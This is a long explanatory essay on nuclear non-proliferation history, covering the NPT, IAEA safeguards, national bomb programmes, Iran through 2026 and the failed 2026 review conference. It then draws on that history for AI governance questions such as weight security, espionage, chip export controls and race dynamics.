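The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated to stop the spread of the bomb, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may not help anyone else get the bomb. The other members may not make or acquire one, and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

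In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil also refused to join, and all six had active nuclear weapons programmes or kept the option open. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

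The right to civilian technology is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's largest weakness. A member may enrich uranium and extract plutonium as long as inspectors can account for the material. It can therefore come very close to building a bomb without breaking the rules, a position known as nuclear latency. About two dozen countries have some of the necessary facilities and skills. Japan, for example, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

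### How inspectors check

Safeguards work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear sites and how much material each one holds. Inspectors measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, which let them assume that a sealed container still holds what they last measured. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if inspectors lose it, they have to measure the material again.

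Under the basic agreement, IAEA inspectors audit nuclear material at the sites a government has declared, so they may never learn of a secret plant with its own uranium supply. Inspectors had visited declared sites in Iraq for years before the Gulf War of 1991, but they learned only after the war how much Iraq was doing elsewhere. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The protocol applies in about 140 countries, but accepting it is voluntary.

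Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency's inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year and checked over 1,400 sites, according to *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, a report in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. But the IAEA has no power to stop a violation. If it finds one, its board of governors can report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

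### Exporters, allies and sanctions

India's test prompted the countries that sold nuclear equipment to agree on common rules. In 1974 a group of exporters published a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect their use. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be especially careful about exporting enrichment and plutonium plants. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses. It also asked most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, including those they had built themselves.

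The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are voluntary. In 2008 its members exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, because the United States wanted closer relations with India. Smugglers such as A. Q. Khan also got around the rules, but only at considerable expense and with long delays.

These measures affect supply. The two superpowers could also reduce demand, because many of the countries able to build a bomb depended on one of them for protection. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia and expected them not to build their own bombs, while the Soviet Union prevented its allies from building them. Governments that kept pursuing a bomb risked sanctions, and a few risked air raids.

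### Kennedy's forecast

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, "and by 1975, 15 or 20". Later in the same answer he spoke of as many as 25. His pessimism was common at the time. Robichaud cites the researcher Moeed Yusuf, who surveyed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that most treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

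| Country | First test | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | Still armed |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | Russia kept the weapons |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | Still armed |
| France | 13 February 1960 | Still armed |
| China | 16 October 1964 | Still armed |
| Israel | No acknowledged test; a bomb by about 1967 | Still armed, though it does not say so |
| India | 18 May 1974 | Still armed |
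| South Africa | No acknowledged test; bombs by the early 1980s | Dismantled its bombs by 1991 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998; able to build a bomb in the 1980s | Still armed |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | Still armed |

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic help and promises about their security. The nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the growth in the number of weapons came from the first two countries to build them rather than from the new owners the forecasters worried about.

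Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by Robert McNamara, his defence secretary. McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four eventually built one, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although they were at least as capable. McNamara's larger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow as the cost fell. The cost did fall, particularly once small centrifuge plants became possible, but most governments still did not try.

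Denis Healey, later the British defence minister, explained the reasoning behind such forecasts in 1960, writing that no country able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted the temptation. Canada was already an exception, since it had taken part in the wartime project and had the reactors and uranium. Still, the overall pattern supported him, and a forecaster with so few cases had little reason to expect it to change.

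### Was it too difficult?

Technical difficulty explains some failures to build a bomb, such as Libya's, but not why Germany, Japan and Sweden have none, since India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs with much less industry.

Swedish military scientists began studying atomic weapons in 1945. The government planned heavy-water reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could have made plutonium for bombs as well as heat and electricity. In the 1950s the commander of the armed forces publicly asked for the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were split, with their women's organisation opposed to the bomb, and the leadership kept putting off the decision while research went on.

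By the mid-1960s Sweden could probably have built a bomb within a few years. But the military doubted that a few bombs were worth giving up tanks and aircraft for, and Swedish leaders privately expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked, despite their policy of neutrality. Cheap American reactor fuel had also made the domestic reactors look like a poor investment. Sweden had largely lost interest in building a bomb by the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

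### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan wanted the bomb more. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who feared that the other would follow, started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while the purchase was going ahead.

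American officials threatened to block the financing of a power reactor and to reconsider the whole relationship with South Korea, including the military alliance. Park gave up the French plant in early 1976. The threat was strong because a South Korean bomb could hardly have made up for the loss of American troops, at least for many years.

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 nuclear test. It bought a Canadian research reactor similar to India's and set up a laboratory to extract plutonium. The United States made it close the laboratory in the 1970s, but Taiwan resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, left for the United States. He had been passing information to the CIA for years. American officials then had the reactor shut down for good.

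The decisive pressure to end these programmes came from the United States, an ally that both governments needed. Inspection and export rules did not stop them by themselves. The United States could not use the same method against North Korea or Iraq, which did not depend on it for their defence. Governments with much to lose usually give way before anyone imposes sanctions, so sanctions fall mostly on the stubborn ones and look less effective than they are.

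### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa had no protector that could make such a threat. Apartheid had isolated it, and in the 1970s it feared the Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. It enriched uranium by its own method and built six simple gun-type bombs. The United States refused to supply fuel for its reactors, but this did not stop the programme.

President F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons program soon after he took office in 1989, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was nearly over, so the danger that had justified the bombs had receded. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Some observers suspect that he did not want a black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. All these explanations concern motives. South Africa's scientists still knew how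 to make a bomb, and the country kept its enriched uranium, though under inspection.

De Klerk disclosed the bombs only in 1993, after engineers had taken them apart. Inspectors then compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the remaining uranium. They could do this because the government wanted to be believed and let them see almost anything they asked for.

### How much did the treaty contribute?

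Robichaud thinks a norm against getting the bomb may matter more than security guarantees, export controls or threats. Nearly every country now belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of them see little military or political value in nuclear weapons. Regional treaties reinforce the norm, because a government that renounces the bomb together with its neighbours has less reason to fear that one of them will build one first. The first regional treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, eventually covered all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

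The treaty's influence is hard to separate from the wishes of the governments that signed it. Countries with no interest in the bomb could join without giving up much, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and cheated. Sweden's case suggests that governments sometimes sign to confirm a decision they have already made for domestic political reasons. The treaty probably helped most with undecided governments. Opponents of the bomb could point to a legal promise, a secret programme became a violation that other governments could punish, and a country could check that its rivals were keeping the same promise.

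### Does civilian help raise the risk?

Even if most countries capable of building a bomb refrain, selling them reactors might make some more likely to try. Political scientists have tested this statistically and reached different answers. Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that countries with more of them were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. He thinks civilian help makes a bomb seem cheaper and quicker to build, which makes leaders who feel threatened more tempted to try.

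Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance: bomb designs, weapons material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Countries that received it were more likely to get the bomb. His cases include French help to Israel, Soviet help to China, and Chinese help to Pakistan. He argues that in each case the supplier was willing to arm a country that would cause trouble for a shared rival.

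Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College studied power reactors in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Countries that had them, or were building them, were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb. Among countries that did seek it, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. He agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but thinks that two political effects offset this:

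- A country that builds power reactors attracts attention. It buys regularly from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies a way in, and it has visible sites and known scientists for them to watch. Inspectors usually come with the reactors.
- Such a country also has more to lose. If suppliers cut it off, it may lose its fuel and its investment in the reactors.

South Korea's retreat in 1976 fits both effects. Miller points out that these effects exist largely because American officials worried about reactors and attached conditions to them. He suggests that the old warning about nuclear energy may have been a "self-defeating prophecy".

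The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. India's Canadian reactor was civilian assistance in Fuhrmann's sense, but it falls outside Miller's definition, which covers only reactors that generate electricity. An enrichment plant bought from abroad is sensitive assistance in Kroenig's sense whether or not the buyer has power reactors. Miller even cites Kroenig's book among the earlier works that found only a weak link between nuclear energy and the bomb.

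All three studies also rest on few cases. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb, so reclassifying one or two can change a result, and finding no significant effect does not show that there is none. Causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements on peaceful cooperation, as Iraq did with France in the 1970s. The evidence gives fairly good grounds for restricting enrichment and plutonium plants, but much weaker grounds for restricting ordinary power stations.

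### Separative work

Enrichment plants are sensitive because making reactor fuel takes most of the effort needed to make bomb fuel. Engineers measure this effort as separative work. They assign each quantity of uranium a value based on its mass and its share of uranium-235, then subtract the value of the uranium that went in from the combined value of the enriched product and the leftover waste. The measure does not depend on the type of plant, so analysts can use it to compare a centrifuge hall with a diffusion plant.

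The first steps of enriching uranium take the most work, as a count of atoms shows. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant that kept all 7 would have to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for reactor fuel. It would have to remove another 140 to reach 20 per cent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent, the level usually called weapons grade.

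Separative work does not follow the number of atoms exactly, and real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but published calculations show the same pattern. Enriching uranium to 4 to 5 per cent takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work, and reaching 60 per cent takes about 99. A country that stockpiles enough civilian fuel has therefore done much of the enrichment work for a bomb, though it would still have to turn the material into a weapon.

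### Iran, 2005–2025

Iran has tested nearly all of these controls. It is a party to the treaty and says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding enrichment and other work, and the following year it reported the case to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the council passed six resolutions, first ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposing sanctions when it refused.

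In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep only a small stock. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, and sanctions were eased. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

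Iran also reduced what inspectors could see. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and concluded that it could not restore that knowledge (IAEA, 2025).

Even so, inspectors were at Iranian nuclear sites almost every day in early 2025 and could measure the declared uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), is that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Grossi later said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, but that it did not mean Iran had a bomb.

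### What the strikes destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, this time over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA judges that the attacks damaged seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a longer war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and again hit Natanz and other nuclear sites.

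The attacks seem to have stopped enrichment at the known plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said so. In October 2026 Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. A government whose main aim was to stop those plants could call the attacks a success.

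It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. The Arms Control Association thinks that the stock enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the first attacks. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite photographs from early 2026 showed regular vehicle activity near the entrance. The IAEA asked to look inside and Iran refused. Shortly before the first attack, Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors have never visited it and do not know exactly where it is.

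### What inspectors can still verify

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections. Iran allowed visits to some undamaged sites, but UN sanctions came back into force later that month because European governments had triggered a clause of the 2015 deal. In November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

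Since the second war began, inspectors have had access only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* summarises the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, in which Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Its inspectors do not know where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. They would normally check highly enriched material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

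On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iranian officials have since said inspectors may return to the sites only once the war has permanently ended and the United States has met Iran's conditions.

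Iran could be refusing in order to hide a bomb programme, or to bargain and avoid giving its enemies a list of targets. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, though they had a much better idea before the attacks. But inspections had not stopped Iran from stockpiling uranium that was 99 per cent of the way to weapons grade, and supporters of the attacks can fairly argue that it is better to remove a growing danger than to monitor it.

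### Can force remove a capability?

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme based on enrichment. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which did not rebuild it. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own. Iran, however, has made its own centrifuges for years and has many people who know how to build more.

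Iraq lost its nuclear programme after 1991 partly through bombing and partly through UN inspections. Coalition aircraft missed many sites because the coalition did not know what they were. UN inspectors found those sites after the war and destroyed the equipment. Iraq had to accept the inspectors' powers because it had been defeated, whereas Iran has not accepted anything similar.

The 2015 deal removed nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium from the country under inspection, but Iran kept the ability to enrich and rebuilt its stock within a few years of the American withdrawal. The attacks of 2025 did not remove that ability either, and they probably left the most dangerous part of the new stock somewhere in the country. Both the deal and the attacks delayed a possible Iranian bomb, but only the deal let outsiders measure the delay.

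Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and in November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Most observers blame Israel. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more scientists, and its ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more.

These killings were an attack on tacit knowledge. If only a few people in Iran had worked on bombs, their deaths could delay it seriously. But the dead men had colleagues and students, and Iran's nuclear establishment employs thousands of people. After the earlier killings, Iran raised its enrichment level to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. That progress is weak evidence about bomb design, which involves different people. Nobody outside Iran knows how many bomb designers are left, and the killings have given the survivors a stronger reason to want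 a deterrent.

### The review conference of 2026

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks in New York and failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran objected to it and also wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its inspected sites, as an earlier draft had.

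The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. Negotiators in 2026 had already cut a great deal from the text to try to reach agreement. The last draft left out North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, which had expired in February.

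The treaty remains in force without a final document, and delegates from most countries said they still supported it. The more serious danger is that governments will decide they need a bomb after all. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in exchange for promises about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but nobody has attacked North Korea, which has them. In recent opinion polls, about 70 per cent or more of South Koreans have said they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Their government has stayed in the treaty and still relies on American protection, as Park's did after 1976.

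## What writers on AI have taken from the nuclear case

In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Carl Robichaud, who quoted them in his essay for Asterisk, is one of several writers who have drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history, including lessons about spies, treaties, export controls and arms races. Whether each lesson applies to AI depends on whether the obstacles that slowed the bomb, such as scarce material and skill, have counterparts there.

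A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. By 2023, training the largest models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it for specialised chips. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

### Where the comparison is weak

Ord offered his history of the bomb to people developing AI and other powerful technologies as an account of a journey through "a nearby land" instead of a map. He pointed out that the world was no longer on the brink of total war, that AI is not in itself a weapon, and that companies or universities might develop it rather than governments.

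*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan, lists more differences. The table shows the main ones.

| | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Public basic science, secret technology | Widely shared across countries |
| Civilian value | Uncertain | Already large |
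| Danger | Plain after Hiroshima | Harder to see and dependent on theory |
| Outside checks | Fairly easy for tests and missiles | Harder |
| Military value of having more | Levels off once a country can retaliate after an attack | No obvious limit |

The entry on secrecy is out of date, since most of the leading American companies now keep the weights of their best models private. The last row matters most for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on missiles partly because extra missiles had stopped adding much to their safety. A government that expects every improvement in AI to bring a further advantage has less reason to accept limits.

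Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the attempt to control the bomb was a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore focus less on the outcome than on how officials received information and made decisions.

### How long a lead lasts

Ord thinks the Soviet spies show why AI safety research has to happen alongside the work of making AI more powerful. He argues that a proposal to leave safety until just before AI reaches general, human-level ability would fail, because even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak in "roughly 2 months to 2 years". Its rivals would then be close behind, and it would have almost no time to spend on safety.

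The lower figure fits the MAUD report, whose findings reached Moscow within about two months. The upper figure is too low for plutonium, which Soviet intelligence reported nearly three years after American physicists had seen its value. Ord himself also objects that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that it could recruit from communist groups in the West. He replies that a belief in open technology might now motivate people to leak in the same way, and he calls his conclusion a guess.

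After stealing the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still needed four years, mainly to make the plutonium. The United States could have done a lot of safety work in that time. An AI company would have less time only if its rivals already had the chips and staff to use what leaked, as some do.

The bomb physicists' own work also supports Ord's advice to start early. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations straight away and found that it would not. This was three years before the first test, when they could still have stopped. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use this episode to argue for low tolerance of risk. They write that Arthur Compton would have accepted a chance of no more than three in a million,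 and that AI developers should stay near that level. The number is historically doubtful because it comes from an interview Compton gave in 1959, and Hans Bethe later denied that the physicists had ever arrived at such odds.

### What a spy could steal

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) examines when theft would help a lagging AI project most. Its answer depends on the "scaling hypothesis", the view that existing methods will produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If this is true, a rival already knows roughly what to do but lacks chips and money, so a stolen idea would add little. If it is false, progress may depend on some insight that is hard to discover but easy to pass on, as implosion was.

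Engineering detail lies between these extremes, and the Soviet spies also delivered a great deal of it. Believers in scaling admit that copying a large AI project also takes a lot of adjustment, and a spy could report how the leading developer had made those adjustments.

Tacit knowledge would be harder to steal because a photographed document would not contain it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has described students learning it by watching whether an adviser's face lights up or falls at an idea. British experience after 1946 supports the point, since even veterans of Los Alamos could not reproduce all of the laboratory's knowledge. But an AI company can offer a rival's researchers a better salary, an option Stalin did not have.

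Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting a model's weights with protecting the designs of nuclear weapons, and warn that dangerous weights, once public, would be "irreversibly proliferated". The comparison is right about secrecy, because nobody can recall a file or a drawing after others have copied it, but it understates what the thief gains. The Soviet Union still needed plutonium before it could use Fuchs's drawings. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and can run it the same day on suitable chips and make more copies.

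If AI capability comes mainly from enormous amounts of computation, stealing a model's weights is worth more because they hold the result of that computation, even if stealing ideas is worth less. The thief still needs chips to run many copies and can't learn from the weights how to train the next model. Stolen weights therefore lose value as the leader trains better models, whereas a bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city decades later.

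### Spies, loyalty and the cost of security

People might steal AI secrets for different reasons than Fuchs and Hall did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more, because companies do most of the work and the penalties for stealing from them are lower than for wartime espionage. It also predicts that some people will be motivated by nationalism, as A. Q. Khan was, or by the belief that software should be free for everyone to use.

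Screening out people with foreign ties can backfire. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Removing these researchers would send much of that talent abroad, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that security good enough to keep out a superpower is implausible. They recommend guarding model weights against terrorists and employees who might publish them.

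The wartime record supports them on both points. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, and the project could hardly have done without refugees, one of whom was the spy Klaus Fuchs. But imperfect security can still be useful. The spies probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and a company might pay a lot for a delay that long.

Whether a longer lead would make AI safer is less certain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* relies on Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's mathematical model of a race in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. In that model, the danger is greatest when the teams are hostile, know about one another's progress and are close together. Spying would contribute to all three. A later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe gives a different result in some cases, because a hostile team that is far behind may see recklessness as its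 only chance of winning.

A reader of the study raised the further problem that, if secrecy worked, the leader would not know it was ahead and would have to assume its rivals were at least as advanced. General Groves acted on much the same assumption about Germany until 1945. The reader also noted that a real government that feared losing could do things the models leave out, such as attacking its rival.

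### Chips and fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that chips are easier to control than ideas or data because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests.

Under the plan, sellers would need a licence that named each chip's recipient, and owners would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips against the declared numbers, with tamper-evident cameras watching between visits. Officials would supervise the disposal of old chips to prevent secret resale. Much of this resembles IAEA safeguards. Unlike uranium, chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip could estimate its location from the delay of signals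 from known points, and switch itself off if it had left the permitted country or its licence had expired.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of rivals cooperating on such controls, saying it united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. But the treaty's main purpose was to stop more states from getting the bomb. A better precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia accepted the help because neither country wanted the material to go missing.

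Chips differ from fissile material in several ways that would make them harder to control:

- Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, so inspectors can treat a hidden stock as a warning. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model.
- A customer can rent chips in another country over the internet. Nobody can borrow the use of plutonium in this way.
- A bomb uses up its material, but the same chips can train one model after another.
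- Training needs far more chips at once than running a single copy of the finished model. Controls on chips therefore do much less once the weights are public.

The computation needed for a given ability can also fall, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023). Developers currently train a model with N weights on an amount of data roughly proportional to N, and processing each piece of data takes work that is also proportional to N. The total grows with N², so a model twice as large needs about four times the computation. Barak thinks this is wasteful because each piece of data adds only a little information to the model, and he expects someone to find a method that needs less computation.

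If he is right, today's data centres may resemble the wartime plants at Oak Ridge. They are so large and use so much electricity that governments can find and count them. A cheaper training method would weaken controls designed around these data centres, much as the gas centrifuge made enrichment plants harder to find. If a researcher published such a method, officials would have little warning.

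Export controls on chips could still gain time, as the attempt to monopolize uranium ore did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that controls on materials and information can reinforce each other. A stolen method that needed fewer chips could undermine export controls, much as the stolen plutonium design weakened the effort to control ore.

### Four months instead of four years

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and China tested its own after 19. By Ord's dates, Britain followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb after five years, China after 15, France after 16, and the Soviet Union after one to three, depending on which test counts. Advances in AI spread much faster. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months.

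The two gaps measure different things. A country either has a bomb or does not, whereas an open model that trails by four months is by definition nearly as good as the leader. The developers of open models are often large companies with many chips, and they choose to release their weights. Epoch's figure therefore shows how soon the public can use an ability first reached by a closed model, not how long a country with few chips would need to train such a model itself.

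The first of these matters for misuse. A group that wants a capable AI model can wait a few months for someone else to pay for the training and then download the result, which no group that wanted a bomb in 1949 could do. But even if the model can help to make a biological weapon, the group still has to do the laboratory work, and it may be delayed by the same shortage of practical skill that delayed Britain's bomb. The nuclear record cannot show how far an AI adviser can make up for that shortage.

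### Races against rivals who were not racing

The United States twice sped up a weapons programme because it feared a rival that had decided against a similar effort: Germany in 1942 and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Some people concerned about AI conclude that nobody should start a crash programme before confirming that a rival has one. They fear that an American government could rush to build advanced AI, with the safety problems unsolved, because it wrongly believed that China was about to build it first.

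They can point to other arms races driven by mistaken beliefs about a rival. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. In the 1970s the Soviet government wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest one in history.

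These cases are good evidence that governments exaggerate their rivals' efforts, but they are selected examples. Groves underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, he called the contest between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The race for the hydrogen bomb was real, and fear of a German bomb was reasonable until the evidence no longer supported it.

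The practical lesson is to pay for better information and to decide in advance what would justify stopping. Some of the signs that revealed nuclear projects may also reveal a secret AI project. Well-known researchers might stop publishing, as American physicists did, and a large data centre needs chips and electricity that outsiders can try to track. But a country that knows its rival is behind may still not hold back, as the United States did not when it built up its missiles after 1961.

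### Would a pause only bring rivals level?

Barak thinks the first project to achieve something new is very expensive, and that the cost then falls steeply until the achievement becomes almost inevitable. The Manhattan Project was expensive because it was rushed. Without it, he argues, the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. He expects that a pause in AI would similarly let several companies or countries catch up with the leader. He does not claim to know whether that would be better or worse than having one leader.

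His account of the cost is right, and centrifuges are a striking example. The simultaneous arrival is less certain. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had physicists who believed by 1941 that a bomb could be built, but Stalin gave his project a high priority only after Hiroshima proved that the bomb would work. Without that proof, governments might have hesitated for very different lengths of time.

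Barak also writes that "what can be built will be built", but most countries able to build a bomb have not done so, and he acknowledges that only nine have one. A delay can also be valuable if political conditions improve in the meantime. Stalin died in 1953, and if the bomb had arrived after his death, the Soviet government might have been more willing to negotiate. Nobody could have counted on this in 1942, just as nobody can tell now whether a pause in AI would end in a better or worse political climate.

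Hendrycks and colleagues object that a voluntary halt would not hold, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The nuclear record offers more support for pauses than they allow, since the suspension of nuclear tests that began in 1958 lasted almost three years without a treaty. However, each government could detect most of the others' explosions. Training an AI model produces no explosion to detect, so a pause in AI would need some other way to check compliance, perhaps through the chips used for training.

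### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from 1946, when the American government adopted a proposal to hand the most dangerous parts of a new technology to an international body. Such proposals would normally sound naive. But many of the plan's supporters had their own reasons for backing it. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because they thought the United States would stay far ahead for decades. A government could likewise endorse an ambitious AI treaty while expecting its rivals to refuse.

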